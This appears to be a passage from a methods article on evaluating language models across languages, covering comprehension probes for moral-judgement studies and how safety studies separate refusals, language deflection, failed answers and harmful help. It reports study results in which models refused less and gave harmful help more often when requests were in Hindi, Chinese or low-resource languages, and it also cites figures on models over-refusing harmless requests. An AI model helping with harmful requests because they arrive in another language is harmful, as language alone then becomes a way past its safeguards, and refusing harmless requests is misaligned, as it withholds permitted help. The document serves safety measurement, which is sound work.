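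A model may also answer correctly without reading the story. Most stories about a nurse and a child involve an ill child, so "Was the child ill?" is a poor test of comprehension. To find such questions, da Silva and Eicher tested models on 36 questions with and without the accompanying text. They call the difference between the two scores the context gain. If a question has no context gain, even a perfect score on it is not evidence that the model understood the text.

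### Who deceived whom, in twelve languages

The test by Moskvina and colleagues shows how much care it takes to prepare a set of factual questions. Each of its 40 items is one or two sentences long. The items use common words, only a few sentence structures, no negation, and names (John, Mary and Lucy) instead of pronouns. Linguists adapted the English items into their native languages. When a direct translation was impossible, they changed a word and kept the structure. For example, Russian has no passive of the verb "help", so "was helped" became "was saved". The models and the human participants answered every question three times, using one word each time.

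English was not the best language for any of the three models. It ranked sixth of twelve for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. For Grok-3, it was one of the top five languages, which did not differ significantly from each other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the twelve languages.

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
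| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Russian | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

Researchers studying moral judgement usually treat the English answers as the standard and ask why the others differ. With DeepSeek-V3, that would mean measuring its Italian verdicts against its English ones, even though it understood English less well. Researchers therefore need to run the probe in English too.

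Moskvina and colleagues also measured how often all three answers to a question were correct or all three were incorrect. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 was more consistent than the human participants, although it got only about half the questions right and they got nearly all of them right. It must have been consistently wrong on many questions rather than guessing afresh each time. Consistent answers are therefore not evidence of understanding, and asking several different factual questions is a much better check than repeating one.

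### Changing only the language of the text

Da Silva and Eicher ran a much larger test with longer texts. They define the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap as how much worse a model's answers get when it reads the same text in another language instead of English. Five models from five developers read 150 articles in English, Portuguese and 16 target languages, from Icelandic and Swahili to Fon and Aymara. The questions, reference answers and models' replies were always in English, so a badly translated question or a model's poor writing in Fon could not produce a gap. The articles came from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators cover many languages that have few other professional translations.

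The main score was Token-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the word overlap between a reply and the reference answer. On questions that required inference or an overview of the article, the models averaged 0.456 in English. Their score for the 16 target languages together was 0.078 lower, a drop of about 17%, and every model scored lower than it did in English. The gap tended to be larger in languages with fewer resources (the correlation of −0.59 given earlier), but there were exceptions. For example, the models did better in Swahili than in Portuguese, which has far more text available.

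The gap for Portuguese alone was 0.061, surprisingly large for a language that leading models handle well. Part of it may come from the scoring. The reference answers were based on the English articles, so a model that reads the English can reuse the same words, while one that reads Portuguese has to find its own. The second model will score lower on word overlap even if it understood just as much. The gaps were also largest on questions about information stated literally in the text, where reusing words helps most, although a model that misses details would produce the same pattern. Da Silva and Eicher report that the gap persists with other metrics, so word overlap can't explain all of it. Still, the average loss beyond the Portuguese gap, 0.016, may be a better estimate of how much weak comprehension lowers scores.

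Human raters gave only partial support. Native English speakers judged individual answers, but they agreed too weakly for their ratings to confirm much. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was below 0.154 on every question they were asked. The raters also compared pairs of answers that one model had given to the same question after reading the article in different languages. They preferred the answer from the higher-resource language in 61.6% of 138 decisive judgements. After allowing for repeated judgements by the same people and of the same pairs, da Silva and Eicher put the probability of that preference between 56% and 74%, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is not.

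A study of moral judgement can use the same design by translating only the story and keeping the question and the answer in English. This removes several sources of error but changes what the study measures. A model may reach a different verdict when it reads a Hindi story and reasons about it in English than when it does everything in Hindi, which is how most Hindi speakers will use it.

### Items with known answers

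A researcher can also test comprehension with moral scenarios on which nearly everyone agrees. One might describe a man who drowns a kitten because he is bored, and another a woman who gives up her bus seat to someone on crutches. If a model condemns the man in English and approves of him in Amharic, it has probably misread the Amharic. The researcher first has to check that native speakers of each language agree about the scenarios, because otherwise the test may measure the cultural differences it is supposed to exclude.

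The set should contain both acceptable and wrong acts, because together they can supply the number that was missing from the earlier formula for observed approval, the approval rate *g* on misunderstood items. Suppose the model approves of every acceptable act it understands and of no wrong act it understands. If it understands a share *c* of each kind, its approval rates on the acceptable acts (*a*) and the wrong acts (*w*) are

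*a* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*g*

*w* = (1 − *c*)*g*

Subtracting the second from the first gives *c* = *a* − *w*, and then *g* = *w* / (1 − *c*). A model that approves of 85% of the acceptable acts and 25% of the wrong ones would have *c* = 0.60 and *g* = 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63.

This works only if *g* is the same for both kinds of act. If the model reacts to single alarming words, *g* will be lower for the wrong acts, and *a* − *w* will overstate its comprehension. Simple items are also easier to understand than dilemmas. A model that fails them is unlikely to understand the dilemmas, but passing them doesn't show that it does.

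Studies of refusal need a different control, because a model that gives no useful answer to a harmful request may be unable to write one. Researchers can pair each harmful request with a harmless one of similar difficulty, matching them on length, rarity of words and number of steps in a good answer. For example, they might pair a request for instructions on breaking into a car with one for instructions on replacing a car's door lock. If a model fails on half of the harmful requests in Yoruba and also on half of the harmless ones, its failure rate on the harmful requests is not evidence of caution.

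Matching the two sets of requests is hard, because harmful requests may involve slang or specialist knowledge that is scarce in the training text. Developers can check the match with a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without safeguards, which they may keep during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the published report on those models' tests, describes such a version. If the helpful-only version performs equally well on both sets in Yoruba, the match is good. Outside researchers can try the same with an open model whose safety training someone has removed, but its language competence may differ from that of the model under study.

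### Leaving out languages the model barely knows

Before the main study, a researcher can set a minimum score on a language competence test and exclude the languages in which the model scores below it. For many languages, no such test exists. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) reports that fewer than 30 languages have comprehensive benchmarks that aren't machine-translated. The paper therefore examined whether a model's translation quality could stand in for other tests, using 14 models and nine benchmarks. For one of the models, Phi-4, the median correlation between translation quality and performance on other tasks was between 0.87 and 0.91 across three measures of translation quality.

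Translation is therefore an easy way to find the languages in which a model is very weak, but a correlation isn't enough to decide where to set the cut-off. The correlation was also measured across languages with a wide range of performance, and would probably be lower among those close to the cut-off, where the decision is hardest.

The cut-off has to take guessing into account. OpenAI reported the following accuracy, in per cent, on translated ARC-Easy science questions in its 2024 system card for GPT-4o:

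| Model | English | Swahili | Yoruba | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 62.1 | 27.3 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 31.7 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 86.5 | 65.8 | 71.4 |

Most of these questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. GPT-4 scored barely above that in Yoruba and Amharic, so a moral survey in either language would have measured little except its answering habits. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1% in Amharic, far below chance, probably because many of its replies contained no usable answer.

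Comprehension has improved a great deal since then. Anthropic first assessed the gap between English and several low-resource languages in its February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU, a test of academic knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. It averaged 93.0% on MILU, which covers English and ten Indian languages. Translated questions can inflate the scores of a model that knows English well, but the slightly older Claude Mythos 5 also averaged 90.5% on INCLUDE, which Anthropic describes as questions from regional exams in 44 languages.

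These improvements limit how much of the difference between languages misunderstanding can explain. If a model misunderstands 5% of the items in a language, those errors can change its approval rate by at most five points. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to account for a 20-point difference between a leading model's approval rates in French and English.

The published averages are less reassuring for the weakest languages. A model that scored 60% in one language and averaged 94.8% in 41 others would still average 94.0% overall. In the text of its September card, Anthropic gives only averages for these tests and warns that the quality of the model's output varies by language. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page shows how large the differences were for five earlier Claude models on professionally translated MMLU questions. One model's results were 96.7% in Hindi and 78.9% in Yoruba,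 and another's were 80.1% and 46.1%. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis charts scores by language, including Yoruba and Burmese, for a smaller version of Global MMLU in its *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*. Researchers also often study small open models, which lag well behind the leading ones.

A minimum score can also distort comparisons between models. In *REALITYTEST*, the test of whether models admit to being AI, the cases that count towards a model's average depend on which languages it supports. The average for a model that supports only English and French therefore covers different cases from the average for one that supports all five languages. A fair comparison would use only the languages both models support.

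### An example with 200 dilemmas

Suppose a researcher gives a model 200 dilemmas in English and in another language, and tests its comprehension of each one. In English the model understands 190 and approves of the action in 176. In the other language it understands 120 and approves in 148. The approval rates are 88% and 74%, as in the earlier example, and the table shows two ways in which the lower one could arise:

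| | Approved, of those understood | Approved, of those not understood | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 171 of 190 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 176 |
| Other language, same judgements | 108 of 120 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 148 |
| Other language, different judgements | 84 of 120 (70%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 148 |

In the second row, misunderstanding explains the whole gap. In the third, the model judges more strictly in the other language, but its tendency to approve of stories it hasn't understood hides part of the difference. The researcher can tell the two apart only by matching each verdict to the probe for the same dilemma. A general test showing that the model understands 60% of texts in the language would be consistent with both rows.

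This assumes a perfect probe. If the probe is a single yes-or-no question and the model guesses when it hasn't understood, it will pass on about 40 of the 80 dilemmas it misunderstood. In the second row, the researcher would then count 160 dilemmas as understood, with 128 approvals, or 80%. The English figure would hardly change, at 89%, leaving a nine-point gap even though the model's judgements are the same. If the model had to answer three independent questions correctly for each dilemma, only about ten misunderstood dilemmas would pass, and the rate would be 87%.

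Even with a perfect probe, the researcher shouldn't compare the 120 dilemmas the model understood in the other language with all 190 it understood in English. The 120 are probably shorter and plainer, and a model may judge plain cases differently from complicated ones. Suppose the model also understands all 120 in English, and approves of 114 of them (95%) in English but only 108 (90%) in the other language. If it approves of 57 of the remaining 70 in English, its approval rate across all 190 is also 90%, and comparing that with the 90% in the other language would hide the difference. Using the same dilemmas in both languages also lets the researcher examine the ones on which the verdict changed.

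The result then applies only to those 120 dilemmas. Dropping the failed items may remove most of the stories with a subtle motive or a complicated chain of blame, where we might expect people in different cultures to disagree. The researcher should at least report which items dropped out and check whether the English verdicts on them differ from those on the remaining items.

### What a correct answer to a probe leaves open

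Researchers usually ask the probe question in a separate conversation so that it can't influence the verdict. But a model near the limit of its competence may read a story correctly one time and incorrectly the next, so a correct answer to the probe doesn't guarantee that the model understood the story when it gave its verdict. The probe also points to the relevant detail, so a model that overlooked the parents when judging the nurse may find them when asked "Did the nurse ask the parents?"

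If both questions are in one conversation, the first may affect the answer to the second. If the probe comes first, it may change the verdict by drawing attention to the parents. If it comes second, the model may adjust its account of the facts to fit the verdict it has just given. A researcher can estimate the first effect by collecting verdicts with and without the probe. Checking the model's written reasoning for factual mistakes also helps, though the reasoning may leave out something that influenced the verdict.

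Factual questions are also a weak test of whether a model picks up moral tone. A Hindi translator might choose a verb for "gave" that suggests the nurse gave the child the aspirin secretly. A model could answer every question about who gave what to whom and still miss that suggestion. The items about John and Mary test whether a model can identify who deceived whom, but not whether it can judge how serious the Greek or Japanese word for "deceived" sounds.

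Researchers could add questions about tone, such as "Does the story suggest that the nurse acted secretly?" Native speakers would first have to agree on the answers, which may be difficult. The raters in da Silva and Eicher's study, who were reading their own language, barely agreed on whether a plain factual answer was adequate.

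## Does the absence of a harmful answer mean that the model refused?

Many safety studies count any answer that does not give harmful help as safe. If a model gives harmful help on 60% of requests in English and 50% in Igbo, a Nigerian language, it looks safer in Igbo, but it may just be worse at Igbo. For example, it could answer a request for help with fraud by writing about the wrong subject, and these studies would count that answer as safe.

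To tell whether a model refused, a study has to separate four outcomes. In a refusal, the model declines the request because of its content, for example because fraud harms people. In language deflection, it declines or evades the request because of difficulty with the language, perhaps by asking the user to write in English. In a realization failure, it attempts the task but gives a generic, mistaken or incoherent answer, such as a few vague paragraphs about how banks work in response to a request for help with fraud. In harmful help, it gives the user something they can use. Only a refusal is evidence that safety training worked. Language deflection and realization failure also leave the user without help, but they may turn into harmful help once the developer improves the model's command of the language.

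Researchers have drawn parts of this distinction before. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that Shen and colleagues measured in 2024 how many answers were relevant and then how many of those were harmful. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI safety institutes from several countries jointly tested two models in ten languages. An answer counted as acceptable only if it was both safe and relevant, and the annotators added a "not applicable" label for cases that fitted neither verdict. Gibberish and invented content were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili.

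Refusal isn't always the right thing to look for, either. *RedVox* (2026), a test of speech models, dropped refusal from its main categories because the best reply to a request for a stereotype often argues against the stereotype without refusing. It separately labels whether the answer relates to the request, which catches misunderstandings.

### Ten models and 296 harmful requests

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) separated the outcomes in much more detail, using models that could fetch web pages. Each of the 296 harmful requests came with the address of a page that contained relevant help. The model first decided whether to fetch the page. If it did, it received a stored copy and wrote an answer. GPT-4o then rated the answer for harm from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Software records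 whether a model fetches a page, so the results for that step don't depend on how the answer is judged.

The requests were in English, Chinese, Hindi and four languages that Nawal and colleagues count as lower-resource (Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole). They tested four small downloadable models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), two larger downloadable models with 27 to 31 billion, and four closed models that companies offer only as a service. The closed models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, none of which is a leading model today.

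A request, a page and an answer can each be in a different language, so Nawal and colleagues varied them separately. When they translated only the request, the models fetched the page more often, in 67.4% of cases on average compared with 46.9% in English. Translating only the page reduced the average harmfulness of the answers slightly, by 0.9 points for the small models and 3.1 for the closed ones, and most answers stayed in English.

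They then kept the request in English and the page translated, and told the model which language to answer in. For the closed models, requiring answers in the page's language instead of English raised the share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4%. The increase was 12.3 points in Chinese and Hindi. In Igbo and Swahili it was 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Did the translations soften the requests?

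A model might fetch more pages for Igbo requests because the translator made them sound less harmful. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o check whether each translated request kept the action, target and constraints of the original. Between 86.5% and 100% passed, depending on the judge and the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro applied a stricter standard to the lower-resource languages and accepted 96.6% of the requests in Haitian Creole but only 74.0% of those in Igbo.

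The strictest filter kept only requests that all three judges accepted, which left 202 of the 296 in Igbo. On these, the ten models still fetched the page 23.3 points more often than in English, down from 27.5 points on the full set. In Swahili, the filter left 263 requests and did not change the 18.9-point gap. The changes in harmful answers also kept their direction in every group of models. Bad translations that other language models can recognise therefore explain little of the difference. Nawal and colleagues could not find suitable native speakers to check the requests.

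They also translated the Igbo requests back into English and gave them to the closed models. These models had fetched pages for 39.1% of the original English requests and 73.3% of the Igbo ones, and they did so for 50.0% of the back-translated ones. Since the back-translated requests were in English, roughly 11 of the 34 points between the English and Igbo results must come from wording that changed in translation to or from Igbo. The other 23 or so points disappear when the models don't have to read Igbo.

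The results for Hindi are less secure. Switching to a different translator reduced the closed models' increase in fetching from 4.3 points to 1.0 and their rate of harmful answers from 65.2% to 59.9%. For Igbo, switching translators left the rate of harmful answers almost unchanged.

### Harmless requests for the same pages

A model might also fetch more pages in Igbo because it uses the tool whenever it is unsure what to do. As a control, Nawal and colleagues replaced each harmful request with a harmless one to summarise the same page. The closed models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, so they had no general tendency to use the tool more in Igbo. However, they distinguished less well between the two kinds of request in Igbo, where the difference between their fetch rates for harmless and harmful requests was 22.0 percentage points, compared with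 56.5 in English.

Among the small models, the difference fell from 35.5 points in English to 1.4 in Igbo, where they fetched the page for more than 90% of both harmful and harmless requests. A model can't object to a request if it doesn't know what the request is for, so this result may reflect poor comprehension rather than a complete loss of caution. The harmless control can't rule this out, because a request for a summary is simpler than most harmful requests. Nawal and colleagues therefore used a comprehension probe to test whether the models understood the harmful requests.

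### What the small models failed to understand

In the probe, each model saw only the translated request, without the page or the tool. It had to say in one English sentence what the user wanted, and GPT-4o compared this sentence with the original English request. A softened description still passed if it named the right task and target. The four small models recovered the goal of 99.2% of English requests, 93.6% of Chinese ones and 82.3% of Hindi ones. In the lower-resource languages, they recovered 48.4% for Haitian Creole, 44.0% for Swahili, 27.1% for Lao and 10.0% for Igbo. Poor translation doesn't explain the Igbo result, because the models recovered the goal of only 14.2% of the Igbo requests that passed the two GPT judges and a back-translation check.

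Nawal and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to audit the answers that GPT-4o had rated as not harmful, sorting them by what happened in each. The table combines the audit results with the harm ratings and the probe results. Each row gives percentages averaged across models, for answers written after the model had fetched the page. For translated requests, the audit doesn't list language deflection separately from other failures.

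| Models | Request language | Goals recovered | Harmful | Refused | Failed | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3–14 billion) | English | 99.0 | 64.3 | 25.7 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| | Chinese, Hindi | 87.8 | 58.4 | 26.4 | 14.7 | 0.5 |
| | Lower-resource | 32.0 | 52.7 | 24.1 | 22.0 | 1.1 |
| Larger (27–31 billion) | English | 99.7 | 56.0 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| | Chinese, Hindi | 96.8 | 64.2 | 26.7 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
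| | Lower-resource | 78.7 | 62.8 | 24.6 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Closed | English | 99.8 | 46.5 | 47.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| | Chinese, Hindi | 98.3 | 67.2 | 28.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| | Lower-resource | 87.6 | 60.7 | 32.4 | 5.1 | 1.9 |

The small models refused about a quarter of requests in every set of languages, but their harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the lower-resource languages. Failed answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, enough to account for the whole drop. Someone who counted only harmful answers would wrongly conclude that these models were more cautious in the lower-resource languages. Most of their answers to lower-resource requests were in English, so many of the failures probably came from misreading the request rather than an inability to write Igbo or Lao.

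Even this comparison makes the small models look better than they are, because it leaves out the decision to fetch the page. With that decision included, their harmful answers rose from 32.3% of scorable requests in English to between 45% and 51% in the lower-resource languages. But when Nawal and colleagues compared the same requests across languages, the rise was significant only for Swahili and Haitian Creole.

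If misunderstanding caused the fall in harm after fetching, the fall should be concentrated among requests that failed the probe. The next table compares the percentage of answers rated harmful when the same requests are made in English and in a lower-resource language. Nawal and colleagues report the results with and without the 80 copyright requests, where the harm is reproducing protected text.

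| Models | Requests included | Goal recovered | Goal not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | All | 79.8 → 69.4 | 71.9 → 55.8 |
| Small | Without copyright | 67.9 → 71.0 | 63.8 → 53.7 |
| Larger | All | 52.4 → 68.5 | 69.3 → 68.9 |
| Larger | Without copyright | 48.2 → 52.7 | 13.3 → 16.7 |
| Closed | All | 48.3 → 75.0 | 36.2 → 76.3 |
| Closed | Without copyright | 47.8 → 67.1 | 42.7 → 70.7 |

Without the copyright requests, harm from the small models stayed about level on requests they understood and fell by 10 points on those they didn't, which fits the explanation well. With the copyright requests included, harm fell by 10 points even on the requests they understood, and by 16 on the others. There may be a good reason to exclude copyright, since a model can understand such a request and still copy the text badly. But the claim that harm fell only where the model misunderstood depends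 on leaving those requests out.

Models gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests they hadn't understood. The page was in English and full of relevant material, so a model could produce a harmful answer by summarising it without working out what the user wanted. In a study without web pages, misunderstanding would probably reduce harm much more.

### Larger models understood and helped anyway

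The closed models showed the opposite pattern. They recovered 98.3% of the goals in Chinese and Hindi, yet their refusals fell from 47.9% in English to 28.2% and their harmful answers rose from 46.5% to 67.2%. Failed answers hardly changed. In the lower-resource languages, harmful answers rose by 40 points on requests whose goal the model had not recovered, but they also rose by 27 points on the large majority whose goal it had recovered. Poor comprehension therefore can't explain most of the increase. Similarly, Aziz and colleagues found that signs of harmfulness remained readable inside the models they studied in lower-resource languages, although the models refused less often.

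Averaging the results for the two larger downloadable models obscures a large difference between them. Across all seven languages, 86.9% of Qwen-3.5-27B's non-harmful answers were refusals, against 30.3% for Gemma-4-31B. Another 43.4% of Gemma's were failures, and the auditing model found some harmful content in the remaining 26.3%, although GPT-4o had rated them non-harmful. Counting every non-harmful answer as a refusal would therefore overstate Gemma's refusals far more than Qwen's.

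The experiment that fixed the language of the answer had a separate label for language deflection. The table shows, in per cent, how GPT-5.4-mini classified the non-harmful answers from that experiment.

| Models | Answer language | Refusal | Language deflection | Realization failure | Some harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Chinese | 50.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 12.6 |
| Small | Hindi | 30.5 | 25.7 | 39.0 | 4.8 |
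| Small | Igbo | 8.9 | 19.3 | 69.6 | 2.2 |
| Small | Swahili | 25.0 | 16.9 | 54.7 | 3.5 |
| Closed | Chinese | 76.6 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| Closed | Hindi | 77.9 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Closed | Igbo | 81.3 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Closed | Swahili | 90.9 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Fewer than one in ten of the small models' non-harmful Igbo answers was a refusal, compared with four in five for the closed models.

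### How far to trust the audit

No person checked the categories that GPT-5.4-mini assigned. When Nawal and colleagues repeated the audit of translated requests but hid which model had written each answer, 94.6% of the labels stayed the same. This shows that the labels are consistent and didn't depend much on the models' reputations, but GPT-5.4-mini could still have made the same mistakes in both audits.

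Generic answers are the hardest to classify. A model may give a vague reply about bank security because it misunderstood the request or because it withheld useful information. Nawal and colleagues count these replies as failures. Counted this way, deflections and failures make up 79.2% of the small models' non-harmful answers in Igbo and Swahili in the experiment that fixed the answer's language. If none of the generic replies were failures, the figure would be 62.5%, which is about 17 points lower but still supports the main result.

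Another problem is that Nawal and colleagues leave out of the harm figures any case in which the model fetched the page but wrote nothing, or in which the judge's rating was unusable. Llama 3.1 8B fetched the page for about 208 of the 296 English requests, but only 60 of its answers were counted. In Lao, it fetched the page for all 296 requests, but only 69 answers were counted. An empty answer is hardly a success, so the table may undercount failures.

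The probe and the audit used separate outputs, so the study shows that poor comprehension and failed answers occur together but can't show that one causes the other. The groups of models also differ in size, training data and safety training, so the study can't determine which of these made the closed models understand and refuse more requests than the small ones.

### Deflected answers in African languages

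In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without web pages. Their benchmark contains harmful and harmless requests in English and seven African languages, and native speakers corrected all the translations. GPT-4.1 labelled each answer to a harmful request as "Jailbroken" (harmful help), "Refused" or "Deflected". The last label is broader than language deflection because it covers any irrelevant, incomplete or evasive answer.

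On average, 16 models gave harmful help on 15.8% of requests in English and 17.2% in six African languages. Judged on harm alone, the models were about equally safe in both. But refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages, and deflected answers rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. The extreme case is the old GPT-3.5, whose rate of harmful help fell slightly, from 39.9% to 38.1%, while its refusals dropped from 56.3% to 17.8%.

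Not every deflected answer is a misunderstanding. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful requests in English, which it surely understands, so some of its deflections must be evasive answers. The harmless requests help here, because a model has no reason to evade those out of caution. Eight models answered them in English and six African languages. These are the averages, calculated from the published results for each model and language:

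| Requests and language | Answered | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, English | 39.6% | 47.8% | 12.6% |
| Harmless, African languages | 32.5% | 39.6% | 27.9% |

Across eight models, deflected answers rose by about 15 points on harmless requests and about 11 points on harmful ones. If caution were the main cause, the increase should have been larger on the harmful requests, so weak language competence explains the pattern better.

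The refusal rates in this table are surprisingly high, even in English. The harmless requests were written to resemble harmful ones, which may cause refusals in a model that reacts to single words. The judge's published instructions also describe the user's prompt as a harmful request. If Akinode and colleagues used the same instructions here, the judge may have mislabelled some ordinary answers as refusals.

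TukaBench also gives an example of deflected answers turning into harmful ones as a model family improved. Given Amharic requests about African settings, Grok-3 deflected about half and gave harmful help on 13.1%. Its successor, Grok-4.3, deflected 27.4% and gave harmful help on 18.4%. In most other languages, the newer model gave harmful help less often than Grok-3.

### Can the judge read the answer?

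All these percentages depend on a judge that may itself be weak in the language. To test this, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers of each of six languages label the same answers, 250 per language from five models. The table gives the majority labels and how often GPT-4.1 agreed with them, leaving out answers on which all three speakers disagreed.

| Language | Refused | Harmful help | Deflected | GPT-4.1 agreed |
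|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 79.8% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 69.5% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 66.1% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 60.6% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 57.0% |

Judged only by how often they gave harmful help, the models were safest in Amharic and Igbo, but they also refused far less often in those languages than in Swahili. GPT-4.1 agreed with people least in the languages where people labelled the most answers "Deflected". Its agreement in Amharic was 57.0%, about what a judge would get by labelling every answer "Deflected". The three Amharic speakers also found the task hard, choosing three different labels for 36 of the 250 answers.

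GPT-4.1 may also have counted far too many refusals. For these five models, it labelled about 66% of answers across the six African languages as refusals, while people labelled only 35% of their sample that way. Some of the difference may come from which requests were picked, because the sample contains just 50 per language, although Akinode and colleagues call it representative. Newer judges agreed with people slightly more often overall (69.5% for Gemini 3.5 and 68.2% for Claude Opus 5, against 65.1% for GPT-4.1), but both agreed less often than GPT-4.1 did in Swahili.

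Nawal and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of one native speaker each in English, Chinese and Hindi. On a scale from 1 to 5, the ratings matched exactly for 85% of answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. They had no native speakers for the lower-resource languages, so they translated a sample of answers into English and had GPT-4o rate them again. The harm label stayed the same for 94.7% of answers in Haitian Creole but only 72.4% in Igbo, where the share rated harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1%. GPT-4o may have missed harmful content when it read Igbo, or the translation may have made confused answers look more useful than they were.

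If GPT-4o did miss harm in Igbo, its errors explain part of the small models' apparent improvement, but not all of it, because up to 73% of those models' answers to Igbo requests were in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the original answers, rated fewer of them as harmful than GPT-4o did in all four lower-resource languages. One check suggests that GPT-4o was too lenient and the other that it was too strict, so the differences between languages are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

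The judge's task is easier when it reads the English original of each request, as in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), because it then only has to understand the answer in the other language. Zhou and colleagues compared two judge models with people on 185 answers and found better agreement on whether an answer was a refusal than on whether it gave unsafe help. Refusals often use stock phrases, but a judge has to follow the content of an answer to decide whether it would help someone do harm. Vij and colleagues used the human verdict when people and the judge disagreed, and concluded that people still need to oversee the judge.

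### Refusal rates for recent models

Refusal rates can also mislead if a study pools harmful and harmless requests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety* found that one model's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.0% in English to 74.0% in Turkish. Another model refused harmful requests at a mostly stable rate, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A single safety score would hide that the first model refuses too little in Turkish and the second refuses too much outside English.

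Developers measure both kinds of error in their system cards. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused only 0.06% of harmless ones. Results on harmful requests differed minimally between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, none of which is low-resource. In languages that the model knows well, most harmless responses are probably refusals or safe alternatives, so the figures can be taken more or less at face value.

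The TukaBench results for other recent Claude models show that a model can refuse less and deflect more in its weaker languages. Claude Opus 4.8 refused about 80% of harmful requests both in English and in the African languages, but Claude Sonnet 5's refusals fell from 83.2% in English to 63.4% in the African languages, while its deflected answers rose from 7.3% to 25.8%. A report that gave only the share of answers without harmful help would show about 91% for Sonnet 5 in English and 89% in the African languages, and would miss the 20-point drop in refusals.

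## When a model fails to refuse, did it miss the harm or fail to act on it?

A model that refuses to help commit fraud when asked in English may comply when asked in Swahili. It may have missed the harm, perhaps because it understood that the user wanted a letter to a bank but not that the letter was deceptive. Or it may have recognized the harm and helped anyway, because its safety training never taught it to refuse in Swahili. The first problem calls for a better command of Swahili, while a little safety training in Swahili might fix the second.

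A single harmful answer could mean that the model missed the harm, or that it recognised the harm but didn't refuse. Comparing refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests helps separate these explanations. A model that can't tell harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones should refuse both about equally often. If it can tell them apart but its threshold for refusing has risen, it should refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

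### Discriminability and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements such as eyewitness identification, turns this idea into two numbers. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The theory assumes that every request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence passes a certain bar. Discriminability, *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence from harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the height of the bar, and a higher *c* means that the model is less ready to refuse.

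Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones in English, so that *d′* is 2 and *c* is 0. If it refuses 50% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones in another language, *c* rises to 1 while *d′* stays at about 2. If it refuses 69% and 31% instead, *d′* falls to 1 and *c* stays at 0.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used these measures to test how a developer's standing instructions affect a model. Across 13 models, the average *c* was 0.30 with instructions that stressed refusal and 0.55 with instructions that stressed answering, while *d′* changed much less. They also warn that a *d′* calculated from refusals doesn't directly measure whether a model recognises harm. It depends on everything from reading the request to writing the reply, so a model that always recognises harm but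 refuses erratically will also have a low *d′*. Researchers have to look at what happens inside a model to tell whether it misses the harm or recognises it but refuses erratically.

### Refusals in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues did both. They gave three small open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, as mentioned earlier, while the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from about 1% to 9.8%.

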